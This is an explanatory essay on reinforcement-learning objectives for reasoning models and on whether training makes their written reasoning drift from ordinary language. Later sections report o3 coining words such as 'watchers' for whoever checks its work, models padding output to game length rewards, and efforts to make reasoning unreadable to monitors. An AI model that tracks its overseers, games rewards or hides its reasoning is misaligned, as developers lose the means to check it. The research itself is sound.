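A finite number of samples can estimate only the first part of this sum. Stopping after $T$ terms gives a weight of $(1-(1-s)^T)/s$. The table compares the average weights under each method, with the ordinary reward as 1:

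| Success rate | GRPO, groups of 16 | Pass@16 training | Maximum likelihood, 16 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 | almost 0 | 1.1 |

Pass@16 training and maximum likelihood training both put far more weight on rare successes than GRPO does. The main difference is that pass@16 training almost ignores problems the model solves fairly often, while maximum likelihood training keeps improving the model on them.

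*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, Google DeepMind, 2025) derives rewards for estimating the pass@k gradient from $n$ responses, where $n$ can be larger than $k$. Each correct response gets $k/n$. Each wrong one gets $k/n$ times the chance that $k-1$ responses drawn at random from the others include a correct one. With $n=16$, $k=8$ and one success, the correct response gets 0.5 and the wrong ones get 0.23. With eight successes, they all get almost exactly 0.5, so the update barely distinguishes right from wrong. With no successes, they all get zero, so the method gives no training signal.

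Other versions also have nothing to reinforce when every response in a group fails. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses one in which a response gets credit only if it is the sole success in its group. In groups of 16, exactly one response succeeds 14% of the time when the success rate is 1%, and almost never when it is 50%. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives formulas for another version, which rescales the group's reward as GRPO does. With $k=4$ and 12 correct responses out of 16, each correct response gets an advantage of 0.02, compared with 0.58 under GRPO.

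### What these objectives change in practice

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with 16 responses per problem. They compared an ordinary reward, pass@8 training and an entropy bonus, for which they tried several strengths and reported the best. ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids, and the team used an easy subset. Each cell below gives the results for the ordinary reward, pass@8 training and the entropy bonus, in that order:

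| Model and test | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2% / 20.7% / 20.9% | 42.6% / 48.4% / 44.0% |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2% / 48.6% / 48.5% | 56.8% / 61.9% / 58.2% |
| Gemma, programming | 37.7% / 35.8% / 35.9% | 61.0% / 71.9% / 65.3% |
| Llama, programming | 67.4% / 63.6% / 63.9% | 72.8% / 79.3% / 74.3% |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% / 26.7% / 4.0% | 8.2% / 44.5% / 8.9% |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% / 29.7% / 8.0% | 8.0% / 43.1% / 14.7% |

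In mathematics and programming, pass@8 training raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes this kind of trade-off to interference between prompts. If an update that helps on a hard problem makes the model worse at an easy one, training does little to correct this, because the easy problem has a weight near zero. Walder and Karkhanis avoided the drop in pass@1 by training with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switching to $k=1$.

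On the ARC puzzles, both scores rose sharply. Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once during training with the ordinary reward, compared with 84% with pass@8 training. Neither reward gives a signal on a puzzle the model has not yet solved, so learning on the solved puzzles must have helped with the others, or else the method kept the model's attempts varied enough to find more solutions. The ordinary reward subtracted the group's average but did not divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, so GRPO might have done better. The comparison also leaves out the starting models, so it can't show whether training extended their abilities.

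Tajwar and colleagues did compare their method, MaxRL, with the starting model. MaxRL differs from GRPO in one line of code, which divides by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation. If one response in 16 is correct, that response gets an advantage of +15, compared with +3.87 under GRPO. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem, MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight comparisons. GRPO showed the usual decline at large $k$.

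This is good evidence that the decline Yue and colleagues found comes partly from the objective, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause it. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because lucky guesses inflate AIME scores at 4,096 attempts.

The weighting can matter a great deal when successes are rare. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier by letting it guess labels and rewarding correct guesses. With the ordinary reward, it made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 guesses per image. With MaxRL and the same number of guesses, it nearly matched supervised training on the correct labels. However, a language model facing a hard proof may never succeed, unlike a classifier that will occasionally guess right because it has a limited list of labels.

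### Bonuses for novelty and variety

A bonus for novelty can give a signal even when every response fails. A simple version counts how often each final answer has appeared and gives rarer answers a larger bonus, for instance 0.1 divided by the square root of the count. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are wrong, and 12 of them answer 24, three answer 30 and one answers 36. The bonuses are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10. These are small, but GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, giving advantages of about −0.5, +1.0 and +3.2. The rarest wrong answer therefore gets nearly as large an advantage as a lone correct answer would.

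This bonus rewards uncommon answers whether or not they are correct. On the AIME, a model could earn it by working through all the possible answers, which would raise its pass@k at large $k$ without improving its mathematics.

A developer can instead measure novelty inside the network, by comparing the numbers that represent each response as the model processes it. These numbers rarely repeat exactly, so the bonus depends on how far they are from those of earlier responses. This can distinguish two methods that lead to the same answer, which a count of answers can't do. But a reworded version of an old solution may also look new.

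The entropy bonus is a cruder way to encourage variety, because it rewards uncertainty about the next token regardless of what the model has already tried. In the comparison by Walder and Karkhanis, it raised pass@16 by 1 to 4 points in mathematics and programming, at most two fifths of the gain from pass@8 training. It lowered pass@1 by about as much as pass@8 training did. On the ARC puzzles, it helped Llama somewhat and Gemma hardly at all. Variety seems to help more when the reward depends on finding at least one correct answer.

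### Learning mainly from wrong answers

When every attempt fails, penalties can move a model away from its failures without moving it much closer to a correct strategy. Suppose a model uses a wrong strategy A 90% of the time, another wrong strategy B 9.99% of the time and a correct strategy C 0.01% of the time. With a learning rate of 1, one penalty on A raises C's probability by about 8% in relative terms, but it raises B's by almost 20%. When the model then samples B, the penalty moves most of B's lost probability back to A.

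On average, these effects nearly cancel. A penalty of 1 for each wrong response and nothing for a correct one equals the ordinary reward minus 1, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r-1] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r].$$

So the average push on C is still about 0.0001, the same as if training had rewarded C's rare successes. In a real model, penalties can achieve more if wrong responses to many problems share a fault, such as stopping too early, because the same weights produce all of those responses.

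*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement* (2025) separates RLVR into reinforcing correct responses and suppressing wrong ones. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on that distinction in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*. They say suppression preserves exploration because it moves probability away from wrong responses without concentrating it on a few correct ones.

In their method, the model answers a question as usual, but the update adjusts the probability of the response as if there had been no question. They call this training in "pre-train space" because pretraining also adjusts the probability of text by itself. This update can affect the model's answers because the same weights produce text with and without the question. On 400 responses from Qwen3-4B, the gradients with and without the question never pointed in opposing directions.

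Reinforcing correct responses in this way made the model worse. Suppressing wrong ones had a striking effect. After 20 steps, the model wrote about 15 times as many passages that change approach and 6.5 times as many that re-examine earlier work. If this training continued, however, responses became excessively long. So Tan and colleagues used it only as a warm-up, with the best results after 10 to 25 steps, and then switched to ordinary GRPO. They call the combination Dual Space RL:

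| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| GRPO | 55.8% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary penalties for 20 steps, then GRPO | 54.4% | – |
| Dual Space RL | 57.5% | 58.5% |

Penalties alone don't explain the improvement, since a warm-up with the question left in place (third row) did worse than GRPO without a warm-up. Dual Space RL beat the best competing algorithm by only 0.5 points for the 4B model and 1.1 for the 8B model. With up to 256 attempts, it stayed ahead of GRPO at every $k$ for the 8B model and most $k$ for the 4B model.

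Tan and colleagues describe standard reinforcement learning as "trapped in local optima", but this claim comes from a conceptual drawing, and their experiments do not test it. A warm-up could just as well improve the final score by moving the model across a plateau, or by getting it to use habits it already had. The latter is plausible here because these Qwen3 models had already learned from the reasoning of stronger models. The method also takes its penalties from GRPO's advantages, which are zero when every response to a question fails, so the model learns nothing from that question during the warm-up, just as in standard GRPO.

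### Why a larger reward may not be enough

If a model rarely uses a better strategy, a developer might try increasing the reward for that strategy. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this idea in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, using three output formats. The easy format required only a boxed final answer, the medium format required the boxed answer to be inside answer tags, and the hard format also required a separate reasoning section first. A response in the hard format also satisfied the other two, so it received all three rewards.

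When the rewards were equal, the models learned the formats from easiest to hardest. With rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for the easy, medium and hard formats, the models still learned the easy one first and made little progress on the other two for the first 150 to 200 steps. After that, they improved on both together.

The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that models gave up significant rewards until the incentive for complexity became "overwhelmingly large". But in the experiment with rewards of 1, 2 and 4, models were only slow to reach the higher rewards. In a third experiment, a response could satisfy only one of the three formats, and all three earned the same reward. Every model settled on the easy format, which lost it no reward.

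Better evidence comes from a test in which models could choose whether to write out their reasoning. They earned 3 points for any accepted format and another 3 for a correct answer, and lost 5 for a wrong one. All of them ended up giving the answer alone. They were less accurate than models that had to reason first in 21 of 24 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 85.5% instead of 92.4% on GSM8K. Because a right answer earned 8 points more than a wrong one, this lowered its average reward by about 0.55 points per response, so the model did settle on a less rewarding way of answering. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since one told the model to reason first and the other left the choice open.

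The size of a reward has a limited effect because how strongly training reinforces a strategy also depends on how often the model uses it. A strategy that earns a reward of 4 and appears once in 10,000 responses contributes about as much as one that earns 1 and appears four times in 10,000. If a strategy never appears, the size of its reward has no effect.

In GRPO, the size of a reward can have no effect on the update. Suppose 15 responses in a group use the easy format and get a reward of 1, while the last uses a format with a higher reward. The last response's advantage is about +3.87 whether its reward is 2, 4 or 1,000, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the difference. Sanyal and colleagues used a version without this division, so in their GRPO runs a higher reward did strengthen the update toward the format that received it.

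### Which designs point towards better responses

Picking out a solution that a model produces once in a million attempts takes about 20 bits of information. If the solution has six stages and the model passes each one 10% of the time, a reliable check on each stage supplies about 3.3 bits, which adds up to the full 20. Pass@k training and maximum likelihood add no information beyond the ordinary check, because they only change how strongly the model learns from a success it has already found.

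Novelty bonuses and penalties help a model rule out wrong answers. Ruling out 16 different answers from 1,000 provides only about 0.02 bits of information, though ruling out a fault shared by many responses can provide far more. A constraint can also rule out many responses at once. Blocking a habit that accounts for 99% of the model's attempts provides 6.6 bits if the solution lies outside that habit, but can still leave a search through 10,000 attempts. Partial credit can guide a model all the way to a solution, but only if the score rises as responses get closer to it. The share of tests a program passes often doesn't rise this way.

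## Whether training moves written reasoning away from ordinary language

An outcome reward, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, usually doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning. Yet reasoning models mostly write their steps in English or another human language, as people do in the pretraining text. This matters to developers because they read the reasoning to check what a model is doing. Researchers have tried to influence the language of reasoning with both rewards and constraints, which makes it possible to compare the two methods.

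### The case for and against a new notation

One view is that enough training will eventually replace ordinary language with something more efficient, because English developed for communication between people, not for solving equations in as few tokens as possible. If a denser notation let a model solve more problems, an outcome reward would favour it, since that reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is in English. Many developers also penalize long responses. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens. Leaving out 150 small words, at one token each, then saves 0.015, which raises the expected reward as long as the success rate falls by less than 1.5 percentage points.

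Training may not favour a private code over English, because a notation helps only once the model can use it. Suppose English reasoning succeeds 60% of the time. The model tries a private code once in 10,000 attempts and succeeds in only 20% of those, because it has had no practice. The formula for rare strategies gives a push on the code of 0.0001 × (0.2 − 0.6), or −0.00004, so training makes the code even rarer. English is then a local optimum, even if a well-practised code would work better.

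The strength of the reply depends on the size of the change. A model can drop small words one at a time, with its reasoning still working at every stage, but it has no such gradual path to a completely new code. So clipped English should appear long before a new language does.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek had hoped that training without human examples would let a model find "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The model did depart from normal writing, but by mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* treats this as a defect and attributes it to the base model's pretraining text, which was mainly in those languages. Training constrained the wording only weakly, because the KL penalty had a strength of 0.001 and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

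For the next model, R1, the team first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples. During reinforcement learning it then added a language consistency reward,

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}},$$

which it computed over the written reasoning. A response with a tenth of its words in another language earns 0.1 less than one entirely in the target language. That is little compared with the reward for a correct answer. But when all 16 responses to a question are correct, language may be the only difference left between them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even this small difference then produces a full-sized update.

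The team tested the reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. The reward prevented this decline, while mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. Any extra reward can compete with the reward for correct answers, so the small drop doesn't show that mixing languages helped with coding. But if mixing languages were a much better way to reason, suppressing it should have lowered scores more.

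### When reasoning returns to English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a more systematic test. The researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and trained three small models on each translation with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They then measured accuracy and the share of words in the language of the question. These are some of the results on translated test problems:

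| Model and language | Accuracy, before / after | Words in that language, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% / 70.9% | 82.9% / 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3% / 74.6% | 94.2% / 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | 62.0% / 69.4% | 95.5% / 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% / 39.7% | 98.8% / 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6% / 68.3% | 87.2% / 8.3% |
| OLMo2-1B, Korean | 6.6% / 46.5% | 93.7% / 14.3% |

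Where the original language disappeared, English replaced it. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. In Llama's Ukrainian run, it happened between about steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply. Responses in English succeeded more often, so training reinforced them, and the next round of samples contained more English. About 16% of the model's words were already English before training, so it didn't have to discover anything rare.

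Harder problems made a switch away from Korean more likely. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K alone, 94% of Qwen's words were still in Korean. When the training data also included harder problems, the share was only 14.5%, and accuracy was 47.5% instead of 43.1%. Part of that gain may come from the extra problems rather than the change of language.

A model could also improve without switching languages. Llama gained almost as much in Thai, where it mostly kept to Thai, as in Ukrainian, where it switched to English. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature in the Ukrainian run from 1 to 0.8, the model wrote 81% of its words in Ukrainian and scored 65.6%, keeping about two thirds of the original gain. The remaining 5 points roughly estimate how much switching to English helped on these problems. On the harder MATH500, the gap was 10 points. Both figures could be too high, because the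 lower temperature may have slowed learning in other ways too.

A language consistency reward also kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, again with a smaller gain in accuracy. The outcome reward favoured a shift towards the language most common in pretraining, and both the constraint on sampling and this change to the reward held that shift back.

### Odd words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, also departed from ordinary English in its written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a study that included samples of this reasoning. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the study found that o3 used words such as "illusions", "marinade" and "overshadow" in opaque but internally consistent ways. On difficult science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. Some passages repeated such words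 several times in a row.

In March 2026 OpenAI traced some of this vocabulary through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on, but later used them more often, and increasingly for whoever or whatever might be checking its work from outside the task. It also used "Redwood", an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. In one passage it wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

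These words had acquired fairly stable new meanings, so they weren't noise, but they were closer to jargon than to a new language. At least one of them, "watchers", is no shorter than the ordinary word, "graders". OpenAI measured how often the words appeared and what they referred to, which doesn't show that they helped the model solve problems.

Safety training may have caused much of the repetition in o3's written reasoning that people later took as a sign of outcome-based training. Reasoning from before the safety training seems to contain much less repetition, and the safety training worked directly on the written reasoning.

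### Trying to make reasoning unreadable

In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers tried to produce reasoning that was useful but hard to read. They used GRPO to train two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and a broader collection of mathematics problems called Big-Math. They varied the sampling temperature, the strength and sign of the KL term, and the response length that earned the most reward. Another language model rated readability from 0 to 100.

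High temperature had the clearest effect. On GSM8K, a temperature of 1.5 with a small entropy bonus gradually filled the smaller model's responses with stray code, foreign words and symbols. Little or no such text appeared at 1.3 or without the bonus. Even with the stray tokens, the model still wrote every step it needed in plain English, and its accuracy held steady or rose.

Much of this junk probably came from the sampling. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 irrelevant tokens, each a billion times less likely than the right one. At a temperature of 1, one of them appears about once in 10,000 positions. At 1.5, one appears about once in 11, so a model trained at that temperature has to learn to solve problems despite the interruptions. On Big-Math, however, a model trained at 1.5 eventually wrote some nonsense even when the researchers sampled it at 1, which suggests that training had made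 the nonsense more likely. Some tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several independent GSM8K runs.

The researchers also reversed the KL penalty to reward the model for moving away from its reference model. The model often solved the problem in readable English and then added hundreds of meaningless or repeated tokens. Adding such tokens is an easy way to increase the KL divergence without helping to solve the problem. If the model always writes a token to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million, that token adds 13.8 nats to the divergence.

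At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models trained with a reversed penalty often stayed readable through two passes over GSM8K. The researchers suggest that a model needs some randomness to find the junk that earns the bonus. The sampling argument therefore applies to bad solutions as well as good ones.

Length budgets were a direct test of whether a model would compress its reasoning. The 7B model earned 1 for a correct answer and lost reward in proportion to how far its response was from a stated number of tokens:

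| Budget | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens, mixed with 500 | About 270 tokens on the 10-token problems, with 86.5% accuracy |
| 500 tokens, mixed with 10 | 88.8% accuracy, and sometimes an invented second problem to fill the space |
| 50 tokens throughout | Hit the target exactly but mostly stopped doing useful calculation |
| Gradually shrinking budget | About 180 tokens, with accuracy down from a peak of 80% to 47% |

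For the last run, the researchers used a gentler reward that allowed some deviation from the budget. They found no good example, in any of the runs, of reasoning that was compressed and unreadable but still effective. The model either left out steps it needed or stopped reasoning and guessed. Larger models might do better, but the result is what one would expect if a dense notation has no workable intermediate stages.

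Rewarding a model for writing more can also produce gibberish. A reader who commented on the study had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, and its reasoning kept getting shorter because the task was too hard. When the reader rewarded responses of about 1,000 tokens, the language became strange, and a target of about 1,600 made it completely unintelligible. The reader had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the invented second problem, since a model with nothing useful to add can still earn the reward by adding filler.

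### Compression, drift and leftover habits

If training compressed a model's reasoning, each token should carry more information and the mix of tokens should become more varied, which would raise the entropy of the token frequencies. In an informal comparison of Qwen models on the same prompts, this entropy was instead about 0.7 bits lower in the reasoning of a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning than in that of an instruction-tuned model told to think first. This is only weak evidence against compression, because training might first remove the stylistic variety common in text for users and compress the reasoning later. The comparison used finished models, so it couldn't show whether entropy fell and then rose during training.

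The shorthand itself is a second reason for doubt. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty, and the model's reasoning becomes more clipped as it goes on, but the abbreviations don't always save tokens. In one puzzle the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. Such abbreviations save effort for a person writing or typing, so the model may be imitating people's notes. Stray Chinese in reasoning also sometimes contains a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a common mistake when typing on a phonetic keyboard.

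Words such as "marinade" may instead become common through random drift. If a word has no effect on success, it should appear about equally often in good and bad responses, so training's updates to its probability cancel on average. They don't cancel exactly in a finite set of samples, so the probability changes randomly. A new word could replace an old one this way without being any better, much as GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on one of two equally rewarded answers.

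An odd word can also be left over from earlier in training, because GRPO reinforces whatever accompanies a success. If a model often writes a certain word just before checking its work, training on the successful checks also makes the word more common, and the word may remain even after the model can check its work without it. Once the word appears in every response, GRPO can't compare responses with and without it. A length penalty wouldn't help much either, since one extra word barely increases the length.

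Whole passages of reasoning can become unnecessary. In a small test, a model had learned to approve or refuse loan applications according to a hidden rule. When the experimenters made it answer at once, it gave nearly the same decisions as when it reasoned first. William Merrill, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

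### Whether the odd text does any work

Removing the unusual text should lower a model's accuracy if the text is useful, but not if it is only drift. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested this as part of a study of 14 models. Accuracy fell sharply when a model had to answer from only the readable parts of its reasoning. But among many responses to the same question, the less readable ones were not noticeably more or less accurate. Reasoning was less readable on harder questions, so comparing accuracy across questions would have been misleading.

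The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because deleting passages leaves broken text unlike what the model normally continues, which could cause mistakes even if the passages meant nothing. As a cleaner test, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* suggests fine-tuning one copy of the original model on the full reasoning and another on the same reasoning with the gibberish removed. If the first copy performed better, the gibberish would probably be useful.

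Some of the illegibility may come from how a company runs the model rather than from training. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test.

The switch to English is the only departure here with good evidence of a benefit. The outcome reward caused it, and the model already had this way of reasoning. High temperature, a reversed KL penalty and forced lengths produced text that pretraining had made very unlikely, but there is no good evidence that this text helped the model solve problems. It is still unknown whether the new meanings in o3's vocabulary help, because nobody has published a test of its accuracy without them.

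Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the models grading responses could, by mistake, see the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. A grader that sees the reasoning may reward clear writing even without instructions to do so. Readable reasoning in newer models therefore doesn't show whether outcome rewards alone would change the language models reason in.
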